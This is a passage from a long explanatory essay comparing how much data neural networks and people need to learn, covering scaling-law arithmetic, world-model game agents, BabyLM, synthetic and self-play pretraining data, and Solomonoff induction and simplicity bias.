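The two also disagree about what to count as data. Some methods learn more from each real experience by replaying it or by practising on imagined experiences. Knoche counts this as a gain in sample efficiency. Byrnes thinks it is irrelevant to a comparison with people, because someone who replays a memory or plays chess in their head is paying little attention to their senses. Imagined practice therefore uses up part of a human lifetime, while a computer can do as much of it as its owners will pay for.

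### Chicks and transformers in the same chamber

A like-for-like comparison would give the network and the living learner the same experience from birth, which researchers can do with chickens but not with children. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, compared newborn chicks with vision transformers, transformers that take images as input.

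The chicks hatched in darkness, and each spent its first week alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. The only object it saw was a solid shape on a screen, turning through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this shape from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar shape. Young chicks become attached to the first object they see, so a chick that spent more time near the familiar shape had recognised it. The chicks did well at recognising their shape from all 11 new angles, even though changing the angle could alter the image more than changing the shape.

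Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a simulated animal moving around in it. The transformers trained on these images without labels. The learning rule gave similar representations to images that occurred within 300 milliseconds of each other and different ones to the rest. Transformers of every size then recognised the shape from new angles at least as well as the chicks did, though the larger ones did better than the smallest. Networks that use the same detectors across the whole image did better still, which fits the idea that a short built-in rule can reduce the data a learner needs.

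At ten images a second, 80,000 images equal a little over two hours of viewing. The researchers estimate that a chick takes in about 430,000 images in its first day. By that estimate, the networks had less visual data than the chicks, though they went through their data 100 times.

The networks also had help that the chicks did not. To get an answer out of a network, the researchers trained a final step on thousands of labelled pictures of the two shapes, though the network still did significantly better than chance without any labels. The rule about time, that whatever appears within a third of a second is probably the same thing, is itself an inductive bias, and it suits a chamber with only one object. The result is good evidence that, for at least one ability, transformers do not need more data than animals. But the test used four very simple environments, and the gap in language could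 have different causes.

*Catapulting* lists other narrow comparisons in which networks do about as well as people, including networks trained on amounts of language similar to a child's. It also compares the number of games that AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go, played against itself with the number that human professionals have played in all of history. Byrnes, who considers AlphaZero's 40 million games an important fact about how it learns, compares it with a single player instead. No professional has played nearly that many games, but each learns from earlier players through teachers and books, which AlphaZero did not have.

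### What unlimited size would save

Patel uses a well-known formula to argue that no increase in a network's size could close the gap in data needs between networks and people. The brain's size might otherwise explain the gap, since larger networks need less data to reach a given level of performance. He puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and leading models at about five trillion parameters.

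The formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Researchers often call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team built to test it. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from its number of parameters *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

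*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.3392 and β at 0.2849. Patel's conclusion follows in four steps:

1. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. With a fixed budget, 1% more parameters therefore means about 1% fewer tokens.
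2. That exchange lowers the size term by α% of its value and raises the data term by β% of its value. At the best split of the budget, the two effects cancel, so α × (size term) = β × (data term). The size term is then β/α = 0.84 times the data term.
3. If the data term is 1, the two together are 1.84. A model of unlimited size has no size term, so its data term can rise to 1.84 without any change in the loss.
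4. The data term is proportional to 1/*D*<sup>β</sup>. For it to grow 1.84 times, *D* must shrink by a factor of 1.84<sup>1/0.2849</sup>, which is about 8.5.

Patel rounds this to 10. If a model now needs 100 trillion tokens, a model of unlimited size would need about 12 trillion, which is still 59,000 times what a person takes in.

The exact constants matter little to this argument. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, and they estimated the constants again from the published graphs. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) contains another fit:

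| Fit | α | β | Size term ÷ data term | Data saved by unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.84 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.05 | 7.1 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 1.31 | 6.2 times |

In general the saving is (1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>, which is less than *e*<sup>1/α</sup>. With α at 0.34, the saving cannot exceed about 19, whatever β is. A 1,000-fold saving would require α below 0.145, less than half of any of these estimates.

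### Outside the range of the fit

The calculation assumes that the model starts from the best split between size and data. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than that, because it is cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, mention models with 2,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 at the best split. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give a size term 5.6 times the data term, and unlimited size would cut the data needed by a factor of about 175. Knoche's argument about the small computer in a car concerns a model like this, if driving follows a law of the same form. Patel's argument is about leading models. With his figure of five trillion parameters, 100 trillion tokens is 20 per parameter, which is about the best split.

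The formula is also being applied far outside the data it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A person's 200 million words are one twenty-fifth of the smallest amount, and an unlimited model size is outside any tested range. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula failed in only one region, where parameters far outnumbered tokens. Five models there had less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of the larger ones had losses up to 70% higher than other models with a similar computing budget. A brain with 150 trillion synapses and 200 million words has about one word for every 750,000 synapses. Fitting the formula is delicate even within the tested range. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts from 4,500 combinations of values and keeps the best result.

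Kim and colleagues trained large models on only 200 million tokens, which happens to be Patel's figure for a person. With the usual training recipe, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it fitted chance patterns in the small dataset. When they penalised large weights up to 30 times more heavily than usual, the loss kept falling as the networks grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks lowered it further. They estimated that averaging an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size would do as well as the usual recipe with 5.17 times as much data.

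That recipe already included repeated passes through the text and fairly large networks, so the figure is not directly comparable with Patel's 10, but both are far below 1,000. In March 2026, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that a group of networks totalling 18 billion parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, matched performance that normally takes a billion tokens. These experiments support Patel's estimate better than the formula does. They also show that the limit depends on how the networks are trained, since changing one penalty made a harmful increase in size useful. The largest network Kim and colleagues used had seven parameters per token, so the brain's ratio remains untested. *Catapulting* suggests that very large networks with unusually high learning rates would generalise in a more human way, but its author calls the idea "unlikely".

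Another objection is that the formula predicts loss, and people do not reach a leading model's loss. Knoche notes that language models already predicted the next token better than people in 2022, so there is no human figure to compare with the amount of data a larger model would need for the same loss. People learn to hold a conversation, plan a day and do a job from 200 million words, but they do not learn most of what is in 40 trillion tokens. Sutskever similarly observes that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply. Part of the million-fold gap comes from the model's broader knowledge, and no calculation has yet separated that part from the rest.

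### The cost of one more skill

Childhood, evolution and breadth concern what a learner has before it meets a new task. Patel argues that none of them explains why an already trained model needs so much data for each further skill. AI companies hire lawyers to write realistic merger documents, consultants to write market research and specialists to turn old files into polished Word documents. By his account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, though an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. He also says that in reinforcement learning a model may attempt a single exercise hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does it once or twice.

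His evidence is what companies buy, which may be far more than a model needs, because they want a skill to work reliably for millions of users and can spread the cost over all of them. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text, and an ensemble that went over 4 billion tokens several times did better than the standard method with 73 billion. In that case, the standard method needed most of its data only because it used data inefficiently. But 4 billion tokens is still 20 times as many words as a person meets by adulthood across all subjects.

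In-context learning takes far fewer examples than training does. But because it leaves the weights unchanged, the model needs the examples or its notes again next time, while a person who has learned a programming language still knows it the next day. Knoche lists continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after training, among the abilities current systems lack.

His essay explains much of the contrast in driving and video games, where the person starts with years of relevant experience and the network with none. Patel's calculation makes it unlikely that size alone accounts for the gap in language, and the abilities of blind and deafblind people make it unlikely that sensory data does. Neither side has explained why models that already know so much still need so much data to learn lasting new skills. The measurement on mathematical text suggests that better training methods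 can cut the data needed by a factor of ten or more.

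## Methods for learning more from less data (2018 to 2026)

The amount of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold, according to estimates that Kim and colleagues cite. Developers who run short of text before computing power have good reason to use more computation to reduce the data they need. Some methods get more out of the data a learner already has, by letting it rehearse, reread or rewrite them. Others add information that the data lack, either knowledge that a programmer writes in or artificial practice material.

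### Practice inside a learned model

A program that learns a game by trial and error usually needs many real moves. It can need fewer if it also learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after a given action. The program can then test moves using the model's predictions, much as a chess player does mentally.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, built a program of this kind from four networks. One turns the screen into a short list of numbers, called the state. Another takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. A third suggests promising actions, and the last estimates a state's value, the total future reward to expect from it. To choose a move, the program does the following:

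1. It samples a few candidate actions.
2. It uses the world model to imagine what would follow each one.
3. It drops the less promising candidates and spends its remaining imagined moves on the rest, until one is left.
4. It plays that action in the real game and trains all four networks on the search and its outcome.

The program also goes back over old moves. An early recording may show it playing badly from a position where it would now do well, so the recorded score can understate the position's value. The program therefore simulates several new continuations with its current skill and averages their values, which requires no more real moves. Suppose a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. One continuation earns nothing and reaches a state worth 5, which gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Another earns 1 and reaches a state worth 4, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The new estimate is their average,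 4.55.

The usual test of such programs is Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 old video games, or about two hours of play per game. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the level of a professional games tester after about two hours of practice. Knoche reports that EfficientZero V2 reached a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. It therefore beat the tester on at least half of the games with the same amount of practice, although it started from random weights and the tester already knew what ladders and enemies were. The mean is higher than the median because the program scored very high on some games.

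Programs that learn from imagined practice still do badly on long games with rare rewards, because a program that has never found a reward has nothing to steer its imagined moves towards. Human players look for keys and doors without being told to. Programs with a built-in reward for exploring can solve these games too, but the best known of them played for tens of billions of frames, compared with 400,000 in Atari 100k.

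The same approach works in larger worlds. In the video game Minecraft, an experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond, and a program must choose more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find one. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, the first program to find diamonds from scratch. Every copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at the game's normal speed. Larger versions performed better and needed less data.

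Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,500 hours of recorded play by hired players (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). It first learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when a reward would arrive. Finally, it practised inside its own predicted video, starting from recorded moments, and learned to favour actions that led to predicted rewards.

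Dreamer 4 was the first program to get diamonds from recordings alone, and it did much better than an earlier OpenAI program that had used 100 times as much data, but it found a diamond in fewer than 1% of its attempts. Knoche adds that it learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the keys pressed. The rest could be plain video, which is much easier to collect.

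This method takes a lot of computation. Dreamer 4 has two billion parameters and was trained on 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips. The method's results also depend on accurate predictions, because small errors add up over a long imagined sequence. Wang and colleagues suspect that even the 15 imagined steps of Dreamer 3 were too many. Hafner and colleagues changed what their network predicts at each step to stop such errors from building up.

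World models are already used at large scale in driving. According to Knoche, Waymo and Tesla both train their driving software inside learned simulators. Both companies still collect far more real driving data than a teenager needs to learn to drive, so world models alone have not closed that gap.

Nobody has yet shown a world model broad enough to train a language model inside. Mathematics and programming have less need for one, since a computer can run the program or check the answer directly. Knoche expects training in a world model to matter more for work that is slow or expensive to check.

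### Knowledge written in by hand

Dubey and colleagues showed how much people rely on prior knowledge when they play a new game. Researchers can also test the role of such knowledge by giving it to a program. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), by Pedro Tsividis and colleagues, describes EMPA, a program that assumes from the start that a game contains objects, physics, agents and goals.

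EMPA's hypotheses are small programs that describe a game. Each one specifies how every kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how a player wins or loses. EMPA uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of these hypotheses as it plays, and it explores by touching kinds of object whose effects it has not yet learned. If it touches a blue square, and the square disappears and the score rises, it infers from this single event what every blue square in the game does, because it assumes that objects of one kind behave alike. It then simulates the game under its most probable hypothesis to plan its next moves.

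Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with people on 90 Atari-style games. EMPA learned new games in minutes of play, about as efficiently as people, and coped with new levels. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels, so it did not have to learn to identify objects in images. Its designers had also chosen a language that could describe all of the games.

Readers of Knoche's essay disagreed about what this shows. One objected that EMPA has no bearing on the efficiency of deep learning because it is not a neural network. Another replied that it suggests people's advantage lies mainly in their priors, since an ordinary learning method matches people once it has similar priors. The reply is convincing for games like these, but it applies less to tasks for which nobody can write down the right assumptions. EMPA could not find a correct hypothesis for a game that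 its language cannot describe. Pretraining can supply a prior for new games without anyone writing down the assumptions, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

### Language models with a child's share of words

Alex Warstadt and colleagues started the BabyLM Challenge in 2023 to find out how much a language model can learn from the amount of language a child hears. In the main track, entrants must train on no more than 100 million words, about half of what Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood. A smaller track allows 10 million. The organisers supply the text, much of it transcribed speech, subtitles and simple writing.

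One of the tests uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "The cats near the dog are asleep" and "The cats near the dog is asleep". A model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The main winner of 2023, ELC-BERT, scored about 85%, about the same as Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model which Meta trained on two trillion tokens, more than 10,000 times as much text as ELC-BERT. ELC-BERT also beat Llama 2 on the organisers' combined score, although Llama 2 was better on a set of general language-understanding tasks.

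ELC-BERT's advantage came from its training task and its design. It learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, whereas most large models only predict the next word. Each of its layers could also draw directly on all the earlier ones. The best system of 2024 combined both tasks, filling gaps in some passages and predicting the next word in others. Many teams tried presenting simple text first, but this rarely helped.

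These results narrow the gap for grammar much more than for knowledge. No model can learn a country's capital from text that never mentions it, and the test of sentence pairs does not cover such facts. This supports Knoche's argument that part of the apparent gap reflects how much more large models have to learn. Computation mattered here too, and in 2024 the organisers found a strong relationship between the amount used to train an entry and its average score.

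### More from the same text

The simplest way to get more from limited text is to train on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes through the same data are almost as good as training on the same amount of new text, and that returns fall quickly after about 40 passes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* with a three-billion-parameter model, which averaged 53.57% on a set of question-answering tests after training on 200 billion tokens twice, and 53.65% after training on 400 billion different tokens once.

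Too many passes through the same text make a network worse at predicting new text, because it starts to memorise details specific to its training data. Kim and colleagues found that a network with 300 million parameters did best with 16 passes through 200 million tokens, provided that training penalised large weights 16 times more strongly than usual. Averaging the predictions of three such networks worked better than the researchers projected for a single network of unlimited size.

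One explanation for the improvement from averaging networks is that each picks up different features of the text. D'Amour and colleagues had found that networks with different random seeds can learn different rules from the same data, and averaging benefits from that variety. Running several networks for every answer takes a lot of computation, but a single network can learn to copy their averaged predictions. A copy with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the improvement from averaging eight networks.

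At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, one would train a network of 10 million parameters on 200 million tokens in a single pass. Training eight networks of 300 million parameters for 16 passes each takes about 3,800 times as much computation. Kim and colleagues estimated a 5.17-fold saving in data at this small scale. They expect the saving to persist with more text, but that is an extrapolation.

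Another option is to have a model rewrite the text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had an existing model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents (again about 200 million tokens) 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia. Training on the originals and the rewritten versions together worked as well as training on 1.48 times as much real text. This figure rose to 1.64 when they put all the versions of a document one after another in a single long document, and to 1.80 when the model instead inserted explanations into the original, linking each part to the next.

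The rewriting model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so some of the gain may come from knowledge it passed on. The researchers think this does not explain all of the gain, partly because the method helped more capable students more. They also found that the method still helps when combined with averaging several networks. Even if the two data savings multiplied fully, the total would be about ninefold, while Patel puts the gap between models and people at thousands to millions of times.

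Yang and colleagues avoided the problem of outside knowledge by training their own writer on the same text. Their method has three steps:

1. Find pairs of related documents in the collection, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it.
2. Take a model that has already trained on the collection and train it further to produce one document of a pair from the other.
3. Give this model documents from the collection, have it write new related ones, and train a fresh model on the real and new documents together.

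Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it misses much of what related documents have in common. To write a document related to another, a model has to work out what the other is about. For instance, given a traveller's notes on coffee houses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain from these extra documents to a weakness in the inductive bias of transformers, which often fail to connect related facts. A transformer that has read only "A is B" may not infer that "B is A". A learner with a better bias would make such links from the original text and need the extra documents less.

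To measure the gain, they compared three models that each processed the same number of tokens in training. One reread a limited collection 20 times. One divided its training between that collection and the new documents. The third had far more real text. Their average scores on question-answering tests were:

| Training data | 200 billion tokens in total | 1 trillion tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
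| Limited real text, repeated | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| The same text plus synthetic documents | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| Far more real text | 53.2% | 57.1% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 42% | 48% |

The limited collections contained 10 billion tokens at the smaller scale and 50 billion at the larger. The third model had 20 times as much real text as the limited collection at the smaller scale, and about ten times as much, read twice, at the larger. Knoche reports that the share of the gain was at best about 60%, in a set of runs that also included a six-billion-parameter model. The share held up when training grew fivefold, but the gain shrank from 2.3 to 0.8 percentage points because extra data of any kind helped less.

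About 15% of the synthetic documents from the smaller experiment made false statements that a checker could identify, compared with 9% from the larger one and 2% of the real documents. The method also needs extra computation to find the pairs, train the model that writes the documents, and produce tens of billions of tokens. At the smaller scale, doubling the size of the network while repeating the limited text raised the average score by 2.7 points, slightly more than the synthetic documents did. Combining the two methods might give a larger gain, since each helped more on different tests.

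### Practice material without facts

Some useful training data contain no information about the world. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes step by step, with each cell's next state depending only on its current state and those of its neighbours. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is one example. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from many cellular automata and had a language model predict them before it saw any ordinary text.

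The grids are 12 by 12 cells, and each cell has one of ten states. Each sequence has its own rule, a small network with random weights. The language model reads one grid after another and predicts what comes next, which it can do well only by working out the rule from the earlier grids. This isolates in-context learning, because word meanings and facts cannot help. The researchers dropped sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to less than half their size, because these were too regular to teach much.

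The model then trained on text in the usual way. With three billion parameters and up to 98 billion tokens of text, it reached the ordinary model's final performance with 1.6 times fewer tokens. The warm-up used only 164 million tokens, saved more than 35 billion, and worked better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which let a transformer look back at earlier tokens. After the warm-up, many more parts of these layers searched for an earlier occurrence of the current pattern.

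On one collection of educational web pages, the gain grew as the model went from 1.6 billion to three billion parameters. On another collection, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved by 8.6% for a model with 400 million parameters and by 5.8% for one with three billion. Gains on reasoning tests were mixed. For instance, the share of school mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Nobody has published a test with the trillions of tokens used to train leading models.

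The best kind of automaton depended on the subject. Learning web text benefited most from complicated sequences and learning computer code from simpler ones, which is consistent with code being more compressible than text. Artificial data are therefore a way to choose an inductive bias to suit the task.

TabPFN takes this idea furthest, for small tables of data such as patients' records. Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues at the University of Freiburg described it in 2022, and their improved version appeared in *Nature* in 2025. To make each practice table, a program generates a random network of causes and effects, uses it to produce rows, and selects some columns as the measurements and one as the answer. A transformer is given most of the rows with their answers and predicts the answers for the rest. After training on about 100 million of these tables, it can make predictions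 for a new, real table in one step, without changing its weights.

This is close to the Bayesian account of in-context learning by Xie and colleagues, except that the researchers chose the prior themselves. The network learns to average over the causal structures that could have produced the table, giving more weight to simple ones because they are more common in the invented tables. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, the 2025 version did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rival methods did after four hours of tuning. Most of the computation happens once, during training. A later version handles 50,000 rows. The method works because real tables are often similar to the invented ones, and it would have no advantage on a table whose answers did not follow that kind of structure.

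The designers of the automata and of TabPFN decided what kind of practice data to generate. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), a second network determines this instead. The system starts with two transformers with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the learner predicts their output. The programming language can express any computation, so in principle the generator can produce any pattern that a computer can.

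The difficulty is deciding which programs to reward. If the generator earned more for output that the learner finds hard to predict, it could simply produce random noise. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward output that would push the learner's weights along the path they have recently been taking. In a simplified version with two weights, suppose that these have recently moved by 3 and 1. To get the reward, multiply each movement by the push that a new sequence would give the same weight, and add the results:

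| Output of the program | Push on the two weights | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern the learner has mastered | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Random noise | 1 and −3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| A new variation on a familiar pattern | 2 and 1 | 6 + 1 = 7 |

The generator therefore keeps producing patterns just beyond the learner's current ability. By round 512 of training, it had written programs for the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Drawing programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average to produce one.

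The learner then predicted real text, images, music and speech without training on any of them, and its predictions improved steadily with more self-play. It also learned in context. In an addition test, it worked out part of the method after about four examples and the rest after about eight. Training on random programs gave much slower progress. Training on artificial grammars, a more specialised bias, worked better for text and code but worse for images and sound.

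Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by extending the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. They split the term for data into two parts:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D<sub>c</sub>*<sup>β</sup> + *C*/*D<sub>u</sub>*<sup>γ</sup>

*D<sub>c</sub>* stands for data about this particular world, such as names, words and facts, and *D<sub>u</sub>* for patterns that occur almost everywhere, such as repetition and nesting. Self-play can increase only *D<sub>u</sub>*, so the loss from missing facts stays the same however long it runs. The loss fell with more self-play about as fast as it usually falls with more real data. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that general patterns may account for an important part of what models gain from real data. Their proposed formula fits the results, but they did not measure the two kinds of data separately.

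The experiments also tested self-play as a warm-up for ordinary training. On recorded sounds, a warmed-up network finished training after reading 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. On images, the warmed-up network read 421 million tokens and the other 588 million. But the sound collection contained only about 152 million tokens, so the warm-up saved roughly one pass through the same recordings and did not reduce the number of recordings needed. Most of the difference in performance had also disappeared by the end of training. The main self-play runs used up to 34 billion generated tokens, nearly 200 times the number of real tokens saved on sound. The same warm-up can be reused for many later models, which spreads that computation across them, but the largest network in these experiments had fewer than 25 million parameters.

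## What no learning method can add (2008 to 2026)

Better training methods have cut networks' data needs several-fold, and nobody knows how much further they can reduce them. One way to find an upper limit is to ask what a reasoner with unlimited computing power could learn from very little data.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, argues in *That Alien Message* (2008) that people extract very little from what they see. He imagines a world where the average person has an IQ of 140. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and over a month and a half astronomers record a single picture of 4,194,304 bits. After years of work, the best scientists suspect that it shows objects in five-dimensional space, and a second picture ten years later fits that theory. A superintelligence with a webcam, he writes, would have thought of general relativity,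 Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, although it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

Yudkowsky accepts that a reasoner cannot expect one more bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but this limit is generous. Suppose a theory takes 1,000 bits to write down and starts with a probability of 1 in 2<sup>1,000</sup>. A thousand ideally informative bits would be enough to single it out. A webcam frame contains millions of bits, although neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another.

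In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal agrees that the first frames would be very informative. Two pictures of a slightly turned apple could reveal solid objects in three dimensions, and a third could reveal acceleration. After that the returns diminish quickly, because frame 21 shows little that the first 20 did not. Several theories would also fit every frame:

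- The camera is in an accelerating spaceship.
- The ground pulls everything towards it with a constant force.
- Objects have a hidden property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground.
- Masses attract one another, as Newton proposed.

Newton's theory looks the least likely of these, since it requires an unseen body more than 10<sup>25</sup> times as heavy as the apple. A video of two apples falling side by side would seem to count against it, because the apples do not visibly move towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each with several billion times that force. Henry Cavendish needed a specially built balance, a 160-kilogram ball and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. Distinguishing Einstein's theory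 from Newton's took even finer evidence, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

titotal had invited readers to try the problem on a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass. Both were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity.

The two writers are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky claims that the superintelligence would *consider* general relativity, and titotal takes this to mean it would give the theory a fairly high probability. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could list every theory before seeing any frame, so considering one requires no data. Giving it a higher probability than its rivals requires data that they predict differently. Yudkowsky also suggests that every detail, even the bend of a blade of grass, could be a clue to the physics of the universe. The computer graphics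 are a good reply, because a picture of an apple can exist in a world with almost any physics.

### Every program, weighted by its length

Yudkowsky's standard for an ideal reasoner is a method that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, now known as Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are computer programs:

1. Write the observations as a string of 0s and 1s.
2. Consider every program that a particular computer could run. The string that a program prints is its account of what has happened and what will happen next.
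3. Give each program a prior probability of 2<sup>−length</sup>, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for every bit. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about one in a million.
4. Exclude every program whose output does not begin with the observations.
5. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next and of those that print 1. The two totals give the odds for the next bit.

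Suppose three programs remain. One is 10 bits long and prints 1 next, and the other two are 12 bits each and print 0. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1, so the method gives a 1 a probability of 67%. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide by Hutter, traces step 3 to Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simplest explanation that fits, and traces keeping every program that fits to the Greek philosopher Epicurus.

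The method has a strong guarantee on its total log loss, a measure of prediction error. A predictor that gave probability *p* to what then happened loses log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits. An even guess loses one bit, a probability of one quarter loses two, and a correct prediction made with certainty loses nothing. If some 100-bit program prints the whole sequence, that program alone gives the sequence a prior probability of at least 2<sup>−100</sup>. The method's total loss is therefore at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is, whereas guessing evenly loses a million bits on a million binary digits.

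The scheme also makes titotal's objection precise. As long as two programs print the same frames, their relative odds don't change. If the spaceship program is 200 bits shorter than the Newtonian one, it remains 2<sup>200</sup> times as likely until it gets a frame wrong.

### Networks that can memorise and still generalise

For decades, few people outside theory found Solomonoff's method useful. Practical guarantees relied on small hypothesis classes, in which a learner that fits its examples will probably fit later cases too. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that this could not explain deep learning. They trained standard image networks on 50,000 pictures from ten categories after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks learned the random labels perfectly but classified only about 10% of new pictures correctly, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels,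 one of these networks classified more than 85% of new pictures correctly, even without the usual measures against memorising.

A network that can fit any labels belongs to a class too large for those guarantees. It could have memorised the true labels too, so its success on new data must depend on which of the many fitting functions training finds and whether that function suits real data.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, argued that real data and neural networks are both biased towards simplicity. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. The chance that a random string has a program even 20 bits shorter than the string is less than two in a million.

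To show that real labels are different from random ones, the researchers used trained networks to compress them. Labels from ten equally common categories take about 3.3 bits each to list. If a network gives every correct label a probability of one half, each label takes only one bit, which saves about 116,000 bits on 50,000 pictures. If the network itself can be described in fewer bits than that, the labels are very unlikely to be random. This worked for two collections of images and for most of the data tables they tried. They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that on a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can reduce the loss by only about 1% compared with guessing.

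The evidence that networks share this bias comes from tests outside the field they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues turned rows of tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into small images with one pixel per column. They then trained networks designed for photographs on them. A guarantee based on compression explained most of the networks' accuracy:

error on new cases ≤ error in training + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

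*K* is roughly the length in bits of the network's compressed description, *n* is the number of examples, and δ is the risk that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 bits, a million examples and a 5% risk, the extra error is at most 5.9 percentage points, however many parameters the network has. GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences that short formulas produce, and the effect was stronger in its larger versions. Language models with random weights had the same bias, so it does not come only from training data.

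There are exponentially more complicated functions than simple ones, so a mild preference for simple ones would make little difference. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of this preference by changing the network's starting conditions. They concluded that it is strong enough to offset the greater number of complicated functions, and that this is a key to networks' success on structured data. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) had identified one reason for such a preference by proving that, in wide networks, an unexpectedly large share of the possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Weights that happen to fit the data are therefore likely to compute something simple.

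### No free lunch for learning to learn

If real data are simple, these results explain why networks do well. Ebtekar and colleagues asked why anyone should expect the next set of data to be simple, and in what sense. They proved that past success is not enough to justify that expectation.

In their example of an unknown function on 19 numbers, the straight line *f*(*x*) = *x* and a cubic rule both fit the three observations. Suppose the learner has already seen every value of a thousand such functions, and each was a straight line. The next function could still be any of the 19<sup>19</sup> possible functions (about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>), and each comes next in the same number of the series that begin with those thousand lines. If all series are equally likely, the thousand straight lines do not make another straight line more likely.

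The proof gives every function a number. The series of problems is then a single function that maps each problem's position to its function's number, so the counting argument about ordinary examples applies to it unchanged. Baxter's theorem on learning from many tasks avoids this result only by assuming that all the tasks come from one environment.

Evolution needs a starting bias for the same reason, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that it came from chemistry. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices, so functions that small circuits compute would have been more common than others from the start.

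### What a better predictor must already contain

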